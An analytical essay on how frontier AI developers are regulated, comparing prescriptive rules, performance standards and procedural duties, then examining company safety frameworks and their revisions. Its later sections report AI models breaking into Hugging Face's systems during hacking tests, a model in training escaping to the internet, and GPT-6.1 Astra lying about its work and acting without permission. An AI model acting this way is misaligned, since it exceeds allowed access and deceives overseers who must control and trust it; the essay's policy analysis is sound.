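# Prescriptive rules and procedural duties in the regulation of frontier AI developers: what each achieves

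## Three ways to write a safety duty, and what theory predicts for each

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their models write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and can find security flaws in other people's computer systems. Governments have begun to regulate how these companies test and release their models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models pose. Several American states have since passed their own laws.

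Every law on frontier AI safety has to settle whether to state exactly which safety measures a company must take or to require the company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Regulators of food, aviation, banking and chemical plants faced the same choice long before. Legal scholars, economists and sociologists have studied it since at least the early 1980s, and most of what they know comes from industries other than AI.

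### One aim, three duties

Take a single aim: before a developer releases a model, somebody should find out whether it could help people break into computer systems on a serious scale. A legislature could pursue that aim in three ways. (The figures in the examples are invented.)

A prescriptive rule states the exact measure, test or number that a firm must meet. For example, a rule might require the developer to run a named set of 200 hacking exercises at least thirty days before release, give the model ten attempts at each and send the scores to the regulator. A clerk could check compliance with such a rule in an afternoon.

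A safety duty can take the form of a performance standard, which sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, the standard might require that a model with its safeguards switched on solve no more than five per cent of a set of exercises that the regulator keeps secret. The developer could meet this limit by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse or monitoring user accounts.

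The legislature could instead write a procedural duty, which requires the firm to assess risks, plan, document and review, but leaves the content largely to the firm. For example, a developer must write down how it will test for dangerous cyber capability, what score would count as alarming and what it would then do. It must also follow the document and keep it up to date. Scholars also call this management-based or reflexive regulation. If the firm judges its own risk or compliance, the duty is also a self-assessment duty.

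Frontier developers already produce documents of this kind. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California law, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Developers also publish a system card with each model, reporting its test results and safeguards. A more demanding procedural duty could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

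These duties differ in how precise they are and in what they act on, and ranking them from strict to lax conflates the two. The most precise duties are exact rules. The least precise are principles, which are broadly worded requirements, such as "take reasonable care", whose meaning is settled only when somebody applies them. Either kind of duty can act on the firm's measures, its results or its management, which makes six combinations. The cyber example covers all six.

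| What the duty acts on | Precise wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's measures | Run the 200 named exercises, ten attempts each, thirty days before release | Test the model by state-of-the-art methods |
| The firm's results | With safeguards on, the model solves at most 5% of the secret exercises | The model gives attackers no serious help |
| The firm's management | File a signed test plan sixty days before release and revise it every six months | Maintain an adequate process for managing cyber risk |

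A procedural duty can therefore be as exact as a speed limit, and a duty about technical measures can be very vague. This is easy to miss because "standard" is used in several senses. Legal economists use it to mean a principle, but a performance standard may be a single number, and AI policy papers use "standards" for any binding minimum.

### How precise a duty should be

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983), which writers on AI regulation still cite, divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without much trouble, and congruent if it brings about the behaviour that the rulemaker wanted.

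His illustration was the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying when the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of training a replacement. It could forbid anyone to fly a commercial aircraft after a sixtieth birthday, which was the American rule at the time. It could forbid anyone to fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors, and disqualify pilots who fall in certain cells. The age rule is transparent, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" rule seems to match the regulator's purpose, but readers will disagree about whom it covers. The tables may sort pilots well, but they require more labour.

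Diver doubted that clever drafting could avoid the trade-off. An exemption for especially robust sixty-year-olds needs a definition of "robust". Defining it as "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, and a test of weightlifting and distance running measures the wrong thing. A list of factors to consider also adds little clarity unless someone states how much weight each factor gets.

Diver also proposed measuring the three qualities by asking a sample of the rule's readers to decide hypothetical cases. The share of answers on which the readers agree with one another measures transparency, the share on which they agree with the rulemaker measures congruence, and the time they spend measures accessibility. He thought these measurements were expensive and imperfect proxies. Researchers who study inspectors and auditors use a measure very like his for transparency, called inter-rater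 agreement, which is how often two assessors reach the same verdict when they judge the same firm by the same standard. Transparency and congruence need separate measures because assessors can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Exact wording does not guarantee agreement either, and John Braithwaite has argued that broad principles can yield more certainty than detailed rules in complex and changing fields.

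In the cyber example, the rule that names 200 exercises is highly transparent. Its congruence depends on whether those exercises still separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which could change as developers release new models every few months. Diver argues that greater transparency may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. Naming a test reduces the risk that a developer will misread a duty to "test adequately", but if the regulator picks the wrong test, the error affects every company at once.

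Diver argues that which error is worse depends on the setting. Exact wording works better where firms can easily conceal a violation (he mentions the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals) and where an agency has a huge number of cases to decide. Flexible or intricate wording is better where a mistaken verdict does a lot of harm. Licensing decisions, which are few and large, usually rest on vaguer criteria than prohibitions do. Pre-release testing has features of both settings. A developer can easily conceal a bad internal test result, which favours exact wording. But major releases are rare, more like bank charters than traffic offences, and a wrong verdict does a lot of harm whether it blocks a harmless model or lets a dangerous one out, which favours flexible or intricate wording.

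Diver observes that the more lawmakers who must agree on a text, and the further apart their values, the more they will favour open-ended wording, because it reduces what they have to agree on. A vague duty in a statute may therefore reflect only a divided legislature, and is no evidence that anyone compared the options and found vague wording to work better.

### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

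Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, recast the choice as one of timing in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He defined a rule as a law whose content the lawmaker fixes before people act, and a standard (a principle, in the terms used above) as a law whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards, when judging what somebody did. He treated complexity as a separate question. For example, Diver's medical tables are a complicated rule, and "no unreasonable risk" is a short standard.

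Rules usually cost more to create than principles, because somebody must work out the right conduct beforehand, but principles cost more to apply, because each firm must work out what the law requires of it and each adjudicator must do so again. Since that work is repeated in every case, a rule is worth writing when the same situation recurs often enough to spread the cost of writing it.

Some small invented numbers show what this means for an industry with very few firms. Suppose a precise rule on cyber testing costs the regulator $6 million to research and write, and $0.1 million to apply to each release. A principle costs $0.5 million to write and $0.6 million per release, most of it spent on engineers, lawyers and officials who have to decide what "adequate" means. If *n* releases take place before the rule goes out of date, the totals in millions of dollars are:

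- rule: 6 + 0.1*n*
- principle: 0.5 + 0.6*n*

The rule and the principle cost the same when *n* = 11. Suppose five developers each make two major releases a year. If the technology did not change for five years, the rule would apply to fifty releases and cost $11 million, compared with $30.5 million for the principle. If the technology made the rule obsolete in six months, the rule would apply to only five releases and cost $6.5 million, compared with $3.5 million for the principle. On these figures, a rule has to stay useful for about thirteen months to recover its higher drafting cost. A food-safety rule that covers five thousand plants would be applied more than eleven times on its first day.

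So far the calculation favours principles for frontier AI, but it leaves out the harm done when developers don't comply. Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can learn cheaply what it requires. Suppose that developers who have to guess what "adequate" means test too little in one release out of ten, and that each such release costs the public $20 million on average. The principle then costs another $2 million per release, and a rule that prevented all such lapses would break even after little more than two releases, or in under three months.

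The same arithmetic can also favour the principle. If the named test is out of date and lets through two dangerous releases in ten, while developers working under the principle make only one such mistake in ten, the rule costs more per release as well as more to write, so no number of releases makes it the better choice. Once the possible harm is large, the cost of drafting hardly matters, and the comparison depends on which wording leads to more mistakes in practice, which cannot be worked out from theory.

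### What a duty should act on

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws the other distinction, which is based on the stage of a firm's work at which a regulator intervenes. The regulator can intervene when the firm plans, by requiring it to analyse its hazards and organise itself to control them; when the firm acts, by specifying technologies or steps; or at the output stage, by specifying results.

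Their leading example is meat safety. American inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, known as "poke and sniff", which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The plant draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each. It then decides how often to check those limits and records the checks. If a limit is breached, the plant must find the cause, correct it and keep the affected product off the market. The plant chooses its own limits and methods, and it needs no approval before it starts. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, take samples and find the plan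 deficient.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, whether a procedural duty is the right instrument depends on how much it costs the government to measure the outcome it cares about, or a close proxy, and on how alike the firms are, both from place to place and over time. If measurement is cheap, a performance standard will do. If firms run similar operations with stable technology, the government can find a good technical measure and prescribe it to all of them. The case for a procedural duty is strongest where outcomes are hard to measure and firms are varied or fast-changing, because the other two instruments work badly there.

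The argument assumes that a firm can usually discover how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can. But Coglianese and Lazer think firms lack the motive to spend money on harms that fall on others, or to reveal what they know. A compulsory analysis forces firms to look for precautions, and sometimes they find ones that pay for themselves. When precautions cost a firm more than they save it, the outcome depends on whether the regulator can make the firm plan in good faith and then carry out the plan. If the regulator cannot, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to leave costly plans unimplemented.

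Frontier developers meet these conditions only in part. They are few and use broadly similar methods, so differences between firms are a weaker argument here than they were for slaughterhouses and sausage makers, but changes over time are a much stronger one. Some risks are also easier to measure than others. A serious cyberattack enabled by a model would be rare and hard to trace, but hacking exercises give a usable proxy for the capability behind it. Nobody has a comparably good proxy for whether a model would resist its developers' control in a situation they never tested. The theory would therefore support a performance standard for some dangers and a procedural duty for others, even for the same model.

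### Self-regulation by legal command

For Coglianese and Lazer, the duty to plan is one of several tools, and the regulator chooses among them on grounds of cost. Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, had given it a larger role in the early 1980s. In his account, modern law had tried to steer families, firms and schools through ever more detailed commands and had run into limits, because no legislature understands the inner workings of all these institutions well enough to direct them. His alternative, which he called reflexive law, shapes the procedures by which organisations govern themselves and leaves the substance to them. Labour law was one of his examples. A statute on collective bargaining settles who may bargain, by what procedure and with what powers, without fixing wages. Applied to a hazardous industry, this approach would require each firm to have a body of people whose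 task is to think about the harm the firm does.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite were more suspicious of firms. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) developed a scheme called enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite had proposed ten years earlier. Each company uses its knowledge of its own operations to write safety rules that fit them. The regulator ratifies the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. The company then runs its own compliance unit, whose head must report to the regulator if management overrules the unit. Breaking the ratified rules is against the law.

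Coglianese and Lazer treat "reflexive" regulation and enforced self-regulation as closely related to their own category. These approaches are similar, but they differ in how much they demand of firms. American meat plants do not need a regulator to approve their safety plans. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a reduction plan but not to carry it out. Saying that an AI law "requires a safety framework" therefore tells readers fairly little unless they also know who judges whether the framework is good enough and what happens to a developer that ignores it.

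### Complying without becoming safer

Two bodies of research describe how firms can satisfy the law while undermining it. In one, Doreen McBarnet, a British sociologist of law who studied corporate finance and tax, worked with Christopher Whelan on what they called creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. British company law, for example, once defined a subsidiary mainly by share ownership and control of the board. A company that wanted to hide debts could set up a business it controlled in practice, but arrange the shares and votes so that the business did not meet the definition, and then leave its borrowing out of the group's accounts. This broke no rule, and the precise definition showed the company exactly what to avoid.

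A developer could similarly train its model to fail the 200 hacking exercises while leaving the underlying skill intact, or describe a substantial new model as an update so that it does not count as a "release". Broad principles are harder to plan around, since nobody can be sure beforehand what will count as a breach. But McBarnet and Whelan did not think principles would solve the problem, because companies and their advisers press for guidance on what a principle means in particular cases, and that guidance soon accumulates into precise rules again.

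Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist, found a different problem with procedural duties. The civil-rights statutes of the 1960s forbade employers to discriminate but gave little detail on how to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These structures signalled a commitment to the law, but an employer could have all of them and still hire and promote much as before. This is paper compliance, which means producing the required documents without changing the practice they describe. In later work, Edelman found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance, so organisations had in effect defined what the law required of them.

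A frontier developer could similarly publish a fifty-page framework, appoint a risk officer and issue a system card with every model, but still release each model on the date and with the safeguards it would have chosen anyway.

Prescriptive rules and procedural duties can both lead to creative compliance and paper compliance. People often associate creative compliance with prescriptive rules and paper compliance with procedural duties, which is a fair first guess. But a developer that writes its own framework can comply with it creatively by setting capability thresholds so high, or wording them so loosely, that no model ever reaches one. Inspectors of any detailed code will also have seen paper compliance with prescriptive rules, such as logbooks that somebody filled in at the end of the month.

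### Where writers on frontier AI stand

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to frontier developers. It recommends that policymakers start with broad principles for safe development and deployment, and set exact rules for a few matters that are ready for them. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build expertise. As knowledge grows, the regime should probably become more rule-based.

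They set out the seven assumptions behind this advice, which makes it unusually easy to test. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

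Two of the assumptions, that firms have the wrong incentives and that regulators know less than firms do, are in tension with the conclusion. When the firm and the regulator also settle between them what the duty means, the situation is close to the one in which Edelman saw paper compliance grow. Schuett and colleagues propose oversight to address this problem, so a government that adopted their principles but neglected the oversight would not be following their proposal. The conclusion depends most on the assumption about judging. Finding a flaw in a test plan is often easier than writing a good plan, but only for someone who can see the test results and has the skill to interpret them.

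Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, have more confidence in procedural duties as a lasting arrangement. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which work when the regulator already knows the course of the road, and argue that AI has too many uses, which keep changing. Their example is a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which fails to prevent discrimination when a model learns to discriminate from postal codes. In Diver's terms, the ban is transparent but incongruent. They prefer a "leash", which requires developers to identify possible failures and harms, adopt procedures to reduce them, document what they do and revise it continually. Regulators may inspect the records, and outside auditors may review the plans. A company whose systems have caused trouble before could face more frequent monitoring or need the regulator's approval for its plan.

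Coglianese and Crum base much of their case on the variety of AI as a whole, from film recommendations to cancer screening to self-driving cars. That argument applies less well to frontier developers, a few companies that build similar models. Their better argument for the frontier is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for any single performance test to cover, and that its risks shift with each new version. They accept that the law might dictate an exact response where the danger and the remedy are both plain. For example, it might require a chatbot to give information about a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself.

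Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, wants the government to write the minimum requirements. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists six conditions for an acceptable federal law. Developers may inform the safety standards but may not set them alone, and a "rules-based approach" must govern any decision to restrict or halt a model's deployment. ARI considers principles necessary but "ultimately insufficient". It accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from or working around its own safety commitments, and objects that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks. That objection fits American law better than European law, given what the AI Act already requires.

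The fuller proposal, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would still write its own safety framework, which would have to address five kinds of risk, including offensive cyber capability and loss of control. For each kind, the developer would have to explain and justify its tests and state its thresholds for action and when it would notify the authorities. A federal regulator would set and regularly revise minimum standards for these frameworks. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours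 unless the government asked a court to extend it.

The label "rules-based" is thus a little misleading. Most of ARI's scheme consists of procedural duties with a public minimum beneath them, which closely resembles enforced self-regulation. The precise rules govern how the state acts. ARI complains that the Trump administration has been blocking model releases on unspecified criteria, and its emergency procedure would constrain officials at least as much as developers.

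ARI also wants a ratchet, under which technical requirements could loosen as the science improves but no revision could reduce the margin of safety. This assumes that regulators can measure the margin of safety separately from the requirements meant to secure it, yet Coglianese and Lazer turned to procedural duties because outcomes are hard to measure. ARI does address the danger Edelman described, that whatever developers happen to do becomes the legal meaning of "adequate". Its regulator would learn from industry practice but exercise independent judgement. Any regime that begins with principles and later draws its rules from company practice needs a similar safeguard.

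None of the three proposals would replace the developer's own plan with a complete code of technical rules. They differ mainly in who decides whether the plan is good enough and how soon exact requirements should take over.

### Four questions

Arguments of this sort end in claims about what companies, inspectors and regulators actually do. Four questions test those claims in any industry.

1. Did firms do what the duty required? The evidence is plain: tests run, documents filed, deadlines kept. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that exact duties should do better here, because firms can learn cheaply what the law wants.
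2. Did different readers of the duty reach the same verdict on the same firm? This is Diver's transparency, and inter-rater agreement measures it. Most theorists expect precise rules to win, with Braithwaite as the notable dissenter.
3. Did firms game the duty, through creative compliance, paper compliance or some mixture of the two?
4. Did the danger fall? An answer needs a count of injuries, emissions, infections or losses, and some way to tell what would have happened without the duty.

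A regime can do well on the first two questions and fail the fourth. A developer might file every document on time and satisfy every auditor without making its models any safer. The fourth question is also the hardest to answer for frontier AI, because the laws are new and the worst outcomes have not happened yet. Regulators of older industries have had decades to count bad outcomes.

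## Safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves

The first safety frameworks for frontier models appeared in 2023, when no law required them. Each company wrote its own, decided what it meant and could change it at will. The companies' conduct under these frameworks is the baseline for judging a law, which has to improve on what developers would have done anyway.

Governments asked companies to make some safety commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and nine more companies joined over the next year. These included testing models before release with the help of outsiders, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and guarding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy and run them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies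 made more specific commitments. This group differed slightly from the first and later grew. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, state which risks it considered intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Neither set of commitments carried a penalty. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that twelve of the Seoul signatories published a framework and that six, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, did not. The summit doesn't account for all twelve, since OpenAI (2025) dates its framework to December 2023, five months before Seoul. The practice did spread, however. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, but they also report that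 most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary.

### From a danger to a release decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI has since had to apply its most demanding provisions. The framework sets out the steps that a model that might be good at hacking would go through.

1. OpenAI chooses the risk categories. It tracks a capability if it can trace a plausible path from it to severe harm, measure it, show that older tools could not do the same damage, and expect that damage to be immediate or beyond repair. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Three categories qualified in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.
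2. It sets two capability thresholds in each category. In cybersecurity a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack when told only the goal.
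3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools it has, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. If the results leave doubt, experts may probe further. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.
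4. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The scores inform this decision without settling it, since the group also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were.
5. Staff list the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, match safeguards to each and report how well the safeguards work. They consider both a malicious user and a model that does harm on its own initiative. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them while it is still in development.
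6. The advisory group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

This is a self-assessment duty, and some of its wording is precise. For example, one sign of Critical ability in AI research is that a model delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But at the fifth step the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework does not quantify. A critique posted on an internet forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and objects that readers cannot tell how much assurance would suffice. In Diver's terms, the framework is fairly transparent about when a model becomes worrying but much less transparent about when it is safe enough to sell.

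### Grading the promises

Two groups of researchers have tried to score these commitments. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. A zero may not mean poor security, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to publish the details.

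Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from much older industries, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion. Much of the median company's shortfall therefore comes from lacking commitments that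 at least one competitor had already made.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where a developer can borrow most from other industries. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no new science, yet the median score on that criterion was zero. More fundamentally, no company had a real process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed. None stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts to trick the model that may succeed. The median score for measures to stop a model from escaping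 its developers' control was 6 per cent. Only four companies scored at least 50 per cent for a commitment to stop development if their safeguards fell short.

These scores measure published text, so a company will score well if it writes a good framework, even if it does nothing to follow it. A careful company that publishes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in its framework to share test results and then released its model Grok 4 without a system card. The criteria also test whether a commitment exists, regardless of its quality, so a developer could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to flag anything.

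The choice of what to grade can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers matters outside the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20 and Meta 5. The two measured different things, so the disagreement does not show that either misread the documents. Stelling's team also revised their scores until few disagreements remained, which made the table consistent but left no measure of how closely the graders agreed independently. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

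The marking scheme also favours precision. Someone who agrees with Schuett and colleagues that exact requirements for this technology would be premature could see much of the missing 66 per cent as prudence. That defence is stronger when a company has not specified a test than when it has not named a risk officer.

### When the author can revise the duty

A company that writes its own duties can amend them instead of evading them, an option no regulated firm has.

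xAI offers the starkest case. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and the final framework of August 2025 left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues report the sequence without claiming to know the motive. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen. An outsider has no means of telling, and the model was on sale either way.

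OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements in an area where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews.

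The case for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves less when a competitor's model offers the same dangerous help. If anyone can get a working attack from another company's model, OpenAI's refusal to write one mostly inconveniences OpenAI's customers. The conditions also prevent a simple downward spiral, because they require OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival. But they tie the careful developer's standard to the conduct of the least careful one, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. The argument also weakens as more companies adopt it, because each can truthfully claim that it adds little to the danger even as the total grows.

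Anthropic had a similar clause in the 2025 version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That version also committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on disclosure, through published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

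Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the pledge. The difference by 2026 was that the company was more likely to have to keep it. Coglianese and Lazer worried that firms would leave burdensome plans unimplemented, but a firm that owns its plan can also avoid the embarrassment of a breach by deleting the burdensome part before it falls due. The new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge when the race is close, which is when commercial pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

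Anthropic and OpenAI at least disclosed their changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a change log, which records that persuasion is no longer a tracked category. Stelling and colleagues observe that when a company gives no such account, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise.

### The pauses of 2026

The duties that companies wrote for themselves look vague and likely to weaken under pressure if judged only by their texts. The best evidence to the contrary is how the companies behaved in the summer and autumn of 2026.

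In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

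Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

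OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, with more limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

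The next stoppage came within weeks. On 20 September a model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's own account. At the end of the month OpenAI also dropped the planned release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

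Anthropic stopped some work as well. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had deleted its pledge to pause the training of more capable models altogether. The August measures differed from what that pledge covered, but a company evidently can stop dangerous work without having promised to.

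It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its own rule. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, since training and evaluations that met the new controls continued. On a lenient reading, the duty had not yet taken effect on 7 August, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed the level it had drawn up new requirements and judged that Astra met them. On a strict reading, a company that cannot rule out the danger should act as though it exists. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, yet in mid-August it still described that update as work to come. The wording supports both readings, and only OpenAI had the authority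 to choose between them.

The release decision had the same weakness, because the framework never stated what test results would be good enough. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations modelled on the July attack, run without the usual safeguards, the older model targeted off-limits systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and OpenAI had further layers of protection behind the refusals, but the framework would not have obliged the company to hold Astra back even if it had refused only 80 per cent of requests.

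### What made the companies stop

The decision of 7 August is the one that can most plausibly be credited to the framework. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acted on test results and expert assessments, which it judged against a threshold it had published more than a year before. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Without the threshold, OpenAI might have treated an outstanding hacking score mainly as a selling point.

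The two-week pause in training looks more like a response to the incident. In August OpenAI cited both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for its slowdown, but in September it said it had paused training after the attack to harden its training systems. The company also conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Before July it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, but following the framework had not led it to apply those safeguards to such runs and tests.

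The September stoppage, which came after a model had escaped its confines, fits the same pattern. The framework listed the ability to undermine safeguards, but only in a second tier of research topics that had no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

OpenAI says its August measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach, according to Free Press Journal. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the pause to a commitment to step in when capabilities advance faster than safety work. These statements deserve limited weight because the company was describing its own motives while under scrutiny.

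The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the most ambiguous case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had become more often dishonest about what it had done and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the interview and adds that Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

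Both accounts can be true. The framework lists honesty and obedience to instructions among the possible grounds for believing that a powerful model is safe, so an advisory group that took it seriously would have had reason to object. But an assistant that lies about its work is also a bad product, and a company with no framework might have withheld it too. OpenAI also did not give up very much by withholding it, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, attributes the decision to a need for more time to meet safety standards. It also says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements at each stage, which leaves open whether the group reviewed this one.

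Outside pressure is the hardest influence to trace in OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, but probably too late to have prompted the decision, since thezvi places the request in the same few days as the news about the model. Scrutiny of the whole industry had been growing since July, and a company facing it gains from being seen to stop. Competition could have pushed OpenAI toward releasing the model, since Anthropic had a strong new one on the market.

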